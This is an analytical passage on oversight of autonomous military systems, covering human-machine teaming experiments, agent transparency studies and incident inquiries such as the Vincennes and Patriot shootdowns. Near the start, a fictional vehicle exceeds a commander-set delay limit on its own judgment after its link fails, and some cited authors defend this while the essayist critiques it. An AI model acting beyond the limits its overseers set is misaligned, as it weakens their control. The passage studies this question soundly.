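2. The commander sets limits. If a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.
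3. Dust rises from the dry track. The vehicle slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, and reports this.
4. A fallen tree blocks the way. The detour would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle sends a message seeking guidance.
5. The message fails to get through. The vehicle takes the detour at once.
6. The commander receives the news partway through the detour, notes that the vehicle has exceeded its limit, and approves.

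Step 4 is a request for guidance. Step 5 comes close to machine override, because the vehicle replaces the ordered route with its own and relaxes a limit the commander set. Hepworth and colleagues defend this as what a good human subordinate would do, and in this case it is hard to disagree. The limit allows three extra minutes on a one-hour journey and the detour takes about four, but the soldier could die if the vehicle waits in a radio dead zone.

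The case is also easy because the detour is safe, the soldier stays stable and the commander approves. If the detour had led into an ambush, the same decision would look like disobedience, and approval given halfway through does not prove that the vehicle had authority when it set off. The order also contained aims that can conflict, namely saving the soldier's life, staying hidden and avoiding delay. This vehicle accepts some delay to stay hidden, but another could interpret the same intent as putting the soldier first and race across open ground, drawing fire onto the unit.

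Limits on single decisions can also fail because small delays add up. A slowdown of 3 per cent and a later detour of 4 per cent would each pass a 5 per cent check, but together they delay the soldier by 7 per cent, so the limit has to apply to the whole journey.

The proposal conflicts with the 2021 US guide over what a system should do when its communications link fails. The Department of Defense wants the system to go to a predetermined safe state, or one of acceptable risk, while it tries to restore contact. The fictional vehicle gives itself more freedom, although "acceptable risk" might include continuing to the hospital if the commander had agreed to that beforehand. Hepworth and colleagues credit an earlier version of meaningful human command to Kate Devitt, who modelled it on the directives that patients write about their future medical care. In her version, a commander would specify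 in advance what the machine may do in various situations. This fits the US precepts better because a human chooses any departure from the order beforehand, but it covers only the situations that someone anticipated.

Hepworth and colleagues' scheme makes accountability simpler than one based on a machine's right to refuse. They reject the idea that autonomous systems leave a gap in responsibility, since a chain of human decisions always leads to their deployment, and they keep the commander accountable for the mission. Whether it is fair to blame the commander depends on whether the commander could have anticipated how the machine would interpret the order.

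There is little evidence yet that commanders could. An earlier assessment by Robert Bunker reached mixed conclusions about whether machines can follow a commander's intent, share understanding or show disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues upgrade each answer to a yes or a qualified yes, citing recent advances in AI and their own story, in which a machine succeeds. Such a story can clarify what success would mean, but it is not evidence that real machines can achieve it. A 2011 Pentagon roadmap, which Grabowski and Rajkowski quote, warned that artificial systems lack the human ability to step outside a problem and reassess it in light of the commander's intent. Current systems handle unfamiliar problems far better than those of 2011, so the warning no longer holds as a general rule, but testers should still look for the failure it describes.

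Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, while the machine's understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". In their story, the vehicle repeats the mission back to the commander before it leaves. This confirms that it received the words but does not show how it would rank the aims if they conflicted. A commander could learn more by asking, before departure, what the vehicle would do if a tree blocked the track and the radio was dead. Testers could then stage that situation and compare the vehicle's actions with its answer.

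## Experiments with people and machines in teams

A vehicle's explanation of what it would do is useful only if the people around it get the explanation in time, understand it and act on it. Psychologists have tested this with simulated drones and robots, though the evidence is fairly limited. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) point out in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* that much less is known about people and autonomous agents working as a coordinated unit than about people using automation.

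The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts Endsley's view that each team member needs the awareness their own job requires. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, prefer a theory in which teammates understand the situation in different but compatible ways and exchange only the information the other can use. On either view, a machine in a team needs to understand its surroundings and its teammates, including what information each teammate will need and when.

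### A synthetic pilot in a drone crew

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the most direct test. A crew of three flies a simulated drone and photographs targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route and tells the pilot about the next target. The pilot flies the aircraft and agrees a height and speed with the photographer, who takes the picture and tells the others whether it is good. They communicate only by text, and the crew can miss a photograph if a message arrives late, even if the message is correct.

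The Air Force Research Laboratory built a synthetic pilot on ACT-R, a software model of human thinking. The pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. Cooke and colleagues recruited 70 students for 30 crews. Ten crews had the synthetic pilot, ten had a student with no experience as pilot, and ten had an experimenter as pilot who knew the task and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes in one seven-hour session.

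The table gives average scores. The last column is η², the share of the variation in scores associated with the type of crew.

| Measure | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score (starts at 1,000, minus penalties) | 293 | 249 | 398 | 0.45 |
| Pilot's own score (same scale) | 608 | 765 | 854 | 0.56 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 | 0.40 |
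| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 | 0.67 |

Cooke and colleagues conclude that crews with the synthetic pilot performed about as well as all-human novice crews under normal conditions. Mission scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of crew, but with ten crews of each kind the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The conclusion also depends on how they handled four missions in which the synthetic pilot stopped interacting with its crew, even when the humans sent well-formed messages on time. Cooke and colleagues treated those scores as missing and filled them in with statistical estimates. That is reasonable in a study of teamwork, but an army choosing a pilot would want the four missions counted. The synthetic pilot's own scores were about three times as spread out as the novices', and they fell over the first four missions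 while the novices' rose.

Its main weakness was anticipation. Researchers distinguish *pushing* information, or sending it before anyone asks, from *pulling* it, or having to ask for it. If the supply truck reports people on the verge before it slows down, it is pushing information. Otherwise, the operator has to pull it by asking why the truck has slowed. As good crews gain experience, they push more and pull less.

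Crews with the synthetic pilot sent 14.9 status updates on average, compared with 19.3 in novice crews and 25.5 in expert ones, and they repeated their requests most often. Novice crews roughly halved their inquiries about one another, from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the last, while those of synthetic crews barely changed (5.5 and 5.8). Cooke and colleagues describe this as more pulling than pushing, meaning more asking for information than offering it. But the synthetic crews also asked fewer questions than the others, so I am wary of concluding that people were constantly questioning a machine that told them little. It seems more likely that these crews communicated too little and never learned what their members needed.

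The experimenters measured team awareness by introducing "roadblocks", such as an unexpected new target, and recording whether the crew dealt with them. Expert crews had about four times the odds of overcoming a roadblock that novice crews had, and about seven times the odds that synthetic crews had. The difference between synthetic and novice crews was not significant. This measure mixes awareness with action, since a crew that notices the new target but runs out of time gets the same score as one that never notices it.

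Before the experiment, the synthetic pilot had averaged 889 in 120 test runs with simple software partners, well above the novices' 765. With human partners it averaged 608, even though the students were instructed in writing to use full sentences and avoid abbreviations and misspellings. Similarly, testers who try a truck only with simulated operators could overestimate how well it would perform with human ones.

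Much of what the pilot did in the expert crews was scripted, so a machine might gain a lot from simple rules about when to give information and when to ask for it. But the expert also flew better, so the timing of messages may not explain the whole advantage. The photography task also has a fixed order of messages, whereas on the road to the post, who needs which information depends on what happens.

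People's beliefs about a teammate also affect how they work with it. In another experiment, Cooke and colleagues gave 20 crews a human pilot but told half of the crews that the pilot was synthetic. The navigators and photographers in those crews made more suggestions to the pilot, reported less workload in later missions and liked the pilot more. The label alone produced these differences, so an operator's favorable opinion of a machine is poor evidence of the machine's awareness.

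### What the machine is doing, why, and what it expects

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) adapted Endsley's three levels to describe what an agent should tell the person it works with. At Level 1 the agent shows its current state, goals and plan. At Level 2 it gives its reasons and the constraints it considered. At Level 3 it gives its forecast, including the chance of failure and how uncertain the forecast is. The truck might report that it is taking the mountain track, that it chose the track because people are on the village road, and that it expects to arrive 40 minutes late with some risk of getting stuck in mud.

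The experiments on this model varied what a simulated agent displayed, not how much it was aware of. They therefore test the operator's awareness of the machine directly, but the value of the machine's own awareness only indirectly. The indirect support is still useful because a truck that only perceives obstacles has no forecast to display.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the most useful of these experiments, because the agent was sometimes wrong. Students directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission the agent recommended a best plan and a second choice. Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays: Level 1 only, Levels 1 and 2, and all three levels. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence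 report, meant the agent was wrong. This is similar to the case where a commander has heard about an evacuation that the truck's cameras cannot show.

The agent's advice was right five times in eight. Participants were best at accepting the good advice and rejecting the bad when all three levels were displayed. Their trust in the agent also rose, with no increase in workload or response time.

Chen and colleagues later reviewed this and other experiments in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018). A replication by Stowers and colleagues separated the agent's uncertainty from the rest of its forecast. Participants again made the best decisions with the fullest display, which included uncertainty, and again reported no more workload. But they took longer to respond, which is a drawback when a truck has to wait in the open for an answer.

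Another experiment in the review, by Selkowitz and colleagues, used a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for a squad on foot. Participants watched for threats while monitoring the mule through one of four displays, and answered SAGAT-style questions. Adding the mule's forecasts to the display modestly improved their comprehension of its reasons and their predictions of what it would do next (η² between 0.06 and 0.07). Trust was highest when the display included forecasts (η² of 0.10), and workload did not change. Showing uncertainty as well brought no further benefit, possibly because these participants only had to follow what the mule was doing, whereas those in Stowers's experiment had to choose between plans and could use information about how uncertain a plan was.

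More explanation can also do harm. Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. The agent gave no reason, a reason ("dense fog ahead"), or a reason with the age of the information ("dense fog ahead, 1 hour"). When participants knew little about the alternative route, the reason alone made them less likely to accept the agent's recommendations uncritically, and they chose better routes. Adding the age of the information removed these benefits. Participants given no reason, and those given both the reason and the age, also trusted the agent more than those given the reason alone.

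Trust was higher where performance was lower, which is a problem for anyone who treats trust as the goal. The result also complicates the supply truck example, in which the age of the information made the dawn order dangerous at noon. Chen and colleagues suggest that participants found the time ambiguous, since "one hour" could mean that the fog had cleared or that it had been thickening ever since. A forecast ("the fog will probably still be there when you arrive") would at least spare the operator from having to work that out.

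In a second RoboLeader experiment, participants had information about both routes. The agent's reasons then did little to help anyone and hurt the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. So the right amount of explanation depends on what the operator already knows, which the truck would have to estimate.

Explanations may also do little to restore people's confidence in a machine they have seen fail. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes a study in which people watched a robot make a mistake and could see its reasoning. The researchers tentatively drew the conclusion in the title. Gao and colleagues likewise caution that a successful team needs more than transparency, and they criticise the original model for covering only the operator's side. Chen and colleagues have since extended it to two-way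 communication. For example, if a truck displays a message that it is avoiding a bridge because of a weight limit, a commander who has heard that engineers strengthened the bridge can tell it to ignore the limit.

### People who give an order to a robot that protests

In the transparency experiments, the machine gives advice, which a person is free to ignore. A machine that questions an order puts more pressure on the person who gave it. Briggs and Scheutz, who designed the robot that would not walk off a table, also studied how people respond to this pressure.

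In Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz's *When Robots Object*, students believed they were testing a robot's ability to understand speech. A small humanoid robot, controlled by an experimenter in another room, finished building a red tower of cans in front of them and expressed pride in it. Each participant then had to order the robot to knock down at least one of three towers, and was told that knocking down more would make a better test. The first time a participant ordered it to topple the red tower, the robot objected that it had just built the tower. The second time, it pleaded that it had worked really hard. The third time, it said "Please, no" and knelt as if sobbing. If ordered a fourth time, it shuffled over and obeyed.

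In an earlier version of the experiment, about half of the participants spared the red tower when the robot protested, and none did when it did not protest. The follow-up compared speech with text on a laptop screen, using 42 students after technical faults spoiled the data from 11 others. Eight of 21 relented when the robot spoke, and 11 of 21 when it wrote. The difference was not significant, and nearly 200 people would be needed in each group to tell whether a gap of that size is real. Briggs and colleagues interpret a further analysis as a hint that speech is slightly more persuasive, which is puzzling because more participants relented in the text group.

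A robot's appearance also seems to matter little. Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, found no significant difference between protests from a humanoid robot and from one with no human shape. People might therefore also consider a protest that a truck sends as a text message.

These experiments do not show whether operators should give way when a robot protests. The robot appealed to sympathy and had no hidden danger to report, and the participant lost almost nothing by sparing the tower. If 45 per cent of operators gave way to any protest, justified or not, enemies could exploit them, and villagers would suffer when the other operators overrode a justified protest. A more useful experiment would borrow Mercado's design by having the robot protest correctly in some trials and mistakenly in others, then counting how often people tell the difference.

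### What 27 experts expected

Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems for *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*. They asked which tasks people and automation performed at the time, how that division should change, and what information the two would have to exchange. They concluded that existing displays and tools did not meet operators' needs and were unlikely to suit a future supervisor overseeing several vehicles and missions at once.

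This is informed opinion from people who are well placed to judge the faults of the equipment they work with, but their expectations about future automation deserve less weight. The 27 opinions are also not independent, because Cook and Smallman used the results from each group to shape the questions for the next, and 13 of the experts came from one commercial supplier of unmanned aircraft. The interviews support a need for better exchange between people and machines, but they cannot show how much it would improve safety.

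### Students, old software and low stakes

The students in the drone crews earned $10 an hour and lost points for bad decisions. A commander whose troops are under fire has much more to lose from both a needless halt and a wrong advance. That pressure could make people rely more on the machine, since checking takes time, or ignore it altogether, and I don't think we can tell which from the laboratory results. No one in these experiments worked with the same machine for months, as a unit would, and learned which of its warnings to take seriously.

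The agents are also out of date. Much of the synthetic pilot's trouble was with language. Its instructions warned that it probably would not recognise "haere" as a misspelling of "H-area", which a current language model would manage easily. Better language would remove the need for stilted messages, but the pilot might still not tell the photographer about a change of height before being asked. The drone-crew experiment would be well worth repeating with a current model as the pilot.

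Recent Army work describes a promising procedure to test in such a repeat. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) discuss how commanders could keep meaningful control when AI systems help to plan operations. Their paper reports no experiment, but it describes two checks that human units already use. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry it out, including the route, the timing and the risks. A back briefing from the truck would cover all three of Chen's levels before departure, when the commander has time to think and the link still works. Experimenters could give half of their crews a truck that briefs back and half a truck that only acknowledges the order, plant a mistaken assumption in some of the plans, and count how many of these mistakes the commanders catch.

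## Accidents and combat use

Researchers cannot plant errors in a real battle to measure how many commanders notice them, but official inquiries have reconstructed a few failures almost second by second. Two of the best documented are the USS Vincennes's shootdown of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and the loss of two allied aircraft to American Patriot missiles in 2003. Both weapons had crews at their consoles, so these cases apply to unmanned vehicles only by analogy. They are still useful because in each case people and software together had a few minutes at most to work out what was approaching.

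### The Vincennes and Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The flight left from Bandar Abbas, which was both a civilian airport and a military airfield. Seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes hit the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

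The ship that shot down the Iran Air flight carried the Aegis system. Hew judged its automatic mode unfit for crowded coasts, but people made the decision to fire that day. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Department of Defense's inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which compared the system's data tapes with the crew's accounts of what they had seen.

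| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Mode III, which any aircraft can send | Mode II, which military aircraft send |
| Altitude at firing | 12,950 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Type of aircraft | Beyond what it could determine | F-14 fighter |

The identification signals come from identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a ship sends a radio query and a transponder on the aircraft answers with a code. One operator aimed his query equipment, which did not follow aircraft automatically, at Bandar Abbas and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from the airport. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, and a military aircraft on the ground probably answered. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that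 label on the large display in front of the captain. Aegis itself never linked a Mode II signal to the airliner.

The reported descent is harder to explain. The operator who called it out had the true, rising altitude on his own screen. Fogarty's team thought he might have misread it, or called out the shrinking distance and been misheard. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of an attack unconsciously distorts new data to fit. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy historian's account, instead points to the computer network, which had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. In this account, when the captain asked about 4474, he was correctly told what the jet was doing. The inquiry's timeline offers some support, since an operator briefly selected track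 4474 when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew reported. The inquiry ruled out a mix-up caused by two tracks sharing a number, but that is not quite what Cox describes.

In Endsley's terms, Aegis perceived the airliner well but did not comprehend what it was. The crew also failed to comprehend what it was, and they then projected an attack. Their false belief seems to have affected their perception too. Several people remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, which the system did not record until 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the wreck was falling.

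A comparison of forecast and measurement, like the surprise test that Dahn and colleagues proposed, would have exposed the error. According to the reports, the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile. At that rate, it would have descended from 11,000 feet at 15 miles to 6,000 feet at 10 miles, where Aegis tracked it nearly 7,000 feet higher. But the crew expressed their belief mostly in speech, so the software had nothing to compare with its own data. The large displays could not show altitude. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking at a way to mark each aircraft on them as "ascending" or "descending".

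Some officers correctly doubted that the aircraft was a threat. One on the Vincennes jumped up and told the captain that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, the captain judged the aircraft harmless. According to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, had better information than he did.

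The captain of the Vincennes also asked for guidance. When the aircraft was 28 miles away, he told his superior that an F-14 was approaching and that he meant to fire at 20 miles unless it turned. His superior agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. The superior had no usable live data link to the ship, so he had to rely on the captain's description, which was wrong. The captain then held fire after the aircraft came within 20 miles because it was not emitting the radar signals he expected from a fighter. Consulting his superior and waiting did not correct the error, because neither brought the recorded altitude to the captain's attention.

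A rule that stopped Aegis from firing at any climbing aircraft that sent only a Mode III signal inside a civil airway could have saved Flight 655, which met all of those conditions. But the US Department of Defense inquiry found that Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed civil routes and had sent every type of identification signal. An attacker who knew of such a rule could therefore have used it to approach safely. The captain also had a recent example of the opposite mistake in mind. In May 1987, the frigate USS Stark did not fire at an approaching Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles then killed 37 of the ship's sailors. Aegis could instead have warned the captain that the target was climbing and required him to confirm the shot, which would have taken a few seconds and left the decision with him.

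The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether this would have been enough. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought this report alone was unlikely to have decided the outcome, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. Crist's view seems more persuasive on the descent, because altitude was one of the few signs of intent the crew could check. But Crowe is right that a correct altitude would not have shown who was flying the aircraft.

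Cox writes that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats, a fact that officials at first cut from the public version of the inquiry. Better information about the airliner would not have changed how the ship came to be in those waters.

### Patriot and the trust of its crews

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The Patriot crews of 2003 mostly believed what their system displayed, unlike the Vincennes crew, who believed something their system's data contradicted.

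On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was starting its descent to a base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that the aircraft was coming straight at them. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen in the Tornado.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) traces the classification to several coinciding faults. The software's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide, when they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode, which all coalition aircraft used.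 The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

The radar measured the Tornado's flight well enough, but comprehension failed because the category "missile" was broad enough to include a friendly jet coming in to land. The software also treated a missing IFF reply as evidence of a missile. How strong that evidence is depends on how often friendly transponders fail. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF mode had "performed very poorly", as it already had in many training exercises.

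If the battery had delayed firing, the Tornado's crew would probably have survived. The Ministry of Defence concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile, and the US Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's own investigation found the battery's crew had followed procedure.

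The second loss began with a missile that did not exist. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the sequence:

1. After the Tornado, commanders kept launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before the system fired.
2. In early April the system displayed a ballistic missile, a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference.
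3. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He wanted only to prepare.
4. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired.
5. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected target, found a US Navy F/A-18 there and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

This time the failure began at perception. The standby order was a sensible safeguard, a kind of forced request for guidance, but it depended on the officer knowing which mode the batteries were in, and he either did not know or forgot. In the machine, a change in readiness also served as permission to fire. Requiring a separate, explicit command to fire would probably have stopped the sequence at step 4, even with no improvement in the software's awareness.

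The Washington Post's *Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that Central Command found operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an incoming missile. Their agreement added very little confirmation if all three groups were looking at tracks from the same kind of system and had the same training to trust it.

Trusting the software's alarms was so risky partly because real missiles were rare. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, eight of them successful and the ninth probably so, among about 41,000 coalition flights. If the software recognised every real missile and mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine true ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be false. At one mistake per 1,000 flights, more than four-fifths would be false. Software can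 therefore classify nearly every aircraft correctly and still be wrong in many of the cases where it recommends firing. This is a severe case of the calibration problem, because the crews needed to know how often an alarm was right but had learned to treat it as always right.

Hawley had warned the Army about over-reliance on the automatic mode in 1992. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no airliners or returning jets. After the 1991 Gulf War the Army nevertheless cut both training and the experience level of its crews. The general in charge of Army air defence training described the crews' job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley concludes that an automated system operated by an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

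After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force required batteries to get outside permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that campaign. But the rule made the system safe for friendly pilots by largely taking it out of combat, since ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request permission. Hawley notes that, luckily, no more ballistic missiles came.

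The Army later taught operators to question the software's classifications, but similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. The problem is not limited to Patriot. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during operations against Houthi missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes an aircraft falsely identified as an anti-ship missile, a radio call of "Stop shooting at us", and almost five minutes in which the responsible officer gave no order to cease fire. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the inquiry blamed, among other things, a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of its strike group.

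Hall, an analyst on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017) that machines can be deceived in ways people cannot, because they lack common sense and a general frame of reference for judging faulty data. The Tornado case fits this argument well. The Vincennes crew did have a frame of reference, based on warnings of an attack over the 4 July holiday and reports of F-14s at Bandar Abbas, but it led them to disregard good data.

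### Drone boats off California

The US Navy's tests of unmanned boats in 2025 are closer to the proposal, since nobody was aboard, but the public evidence is much weaker, consisting largely of press reports that rely partly on unnamed sources.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that an unmanned boat had stalled during a test off California in July. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit the stalled boat's side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. In a separate test weeks earlier, an unmanned boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the sea, but rescuers recovered him. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from other suppliers.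 The Navy and the two builders declined to comment.

This is not enough information to tell which level of awareness failed in the collision. The moving boat may not have detected the stalled one, may have detected it but predicted that it would move away, or may have assessed the situation correctly without that assessment reaching the engine controls. The boats' logs, if they exist, should show which of these happened.

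The towing accident suggests a simpler remedy: a boat under tow should ignore any command to run its engine at full power. To do this, it only has to detect that it is being towed, much as a naval mine that must disarm itself when its mooring breaks only has to detect the break. A switch on the towing point might be enough to detect a tow.

In a third case, which The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025, more than a dozen boats in a May exercise rejected their commands and automatically idled. Their designers had intended idling as a fail-safe, but it was unsafe there because other vessels could hit the motionless boats, and sailors warned of a risk to life. The July collision, which involved a stalled boat, shows that a stopped vessel still needs to signal that it has stopped, and that others need to notice.

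### Drones that continue without a link

In Ukraine, jamming gives both sides a strong reason to build drones that can finish a flight on their own. Most of these drones automate only a narrow task, well short of full onboard autonomy, which Bondar and Mande say nobody has fielded.

Some drones can work out their position without satellite signals by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. In others, software takes over only for the last part of an attack. An operator selects an object on the screen while the control link works, and the software keeps the drone heading for it after the link fails. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, CSIS, March 2025) estimates that autonomous navigation raised the rate of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

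If the estimate is even roughly right, it explains why armies want the technology. But it measures how often drones reach their targets, not how often the target was still the right one. Following a shape from one image to the next requires perception and a very short projection, but the software does not need to understand what the shape is. If a crew abandons the vehicle and medics run to it in the final seconds, the software may detect no change relevant to its task.

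Losing the link also means that the drone cannot refer uncertain cases to an operator. It can then continue, search again, turn away or come down, and its designers have usually chosen which in advance. Developers publish very little about that choice or how low the software's confidence must fall to trigger it, though both matter more for a safety requirement than the success rate.

Claims of greater independence are difficult to check. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself. Examiners can identify a camera and a processor in wreckage, but this hardware is better evidence of what the software could do than of what it did. Earlier, in 2021, a United Nations panel reported that Kargu-2 drones used in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The panel did not establish that any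 had chosen a target alone, and the Turkish manufacturer denied that they could do so.

### Failures without a count of successes

Because inquiries follow disasters, the record contains far more failures than successes. In the month before the Vincennes incident, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges to aircraft, including 125 to Iranian military aircraft and two to civil aircraft, and shot none of them down. Nobody investigated whether the crews had understood those situations or had been lucky. The two aircraft lost to Patriot amount to about one for every 20,000 coalition flights, but this is not a failure rate, since many flights may never have come near a battery in automatic mode.

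More of the evidence is classified or missing. The Defense Science Board published a short summary and kept its full report classified. The Fogarty report has many redacted passages, and its investigators did not have the airliner's flight recorder. The tapes could not show what the captain and his two senior advisers had selected on their displays, so even in the best-documented case nobody can say exactly what the captain saw.

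The people giving accounts also have an interest in who is blamed. In his endorsement, Crowe placed the principal responsibility for Flight 655 on Iran, while Iran maintained that the Americans had fired deliberately. Armies investigating their own crews may prefer to blame equipment or the confusion of battle, and manufacturers may prefer to blame operators. The findings most worth relying on are therefore those that go against the interests of the people who made them, such as Fogarty's opinion that a captain in his own service might have held fire if he had used only the ship's data.

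Investigators can partly test whether a safeguard would have changed an outcome. Engineers could replay the Vincennes tapes through a program that warns when an aircraft reported to be attacking is climbing, and the program would give its warning well before the ship fired its missiles. They could also run the program on recordings of real attacks to see how often it gave false warnings. These tests cannot show whether the captain would have believed the warning with his gun jammed, the ship heeling over and less than a minute left to decide.
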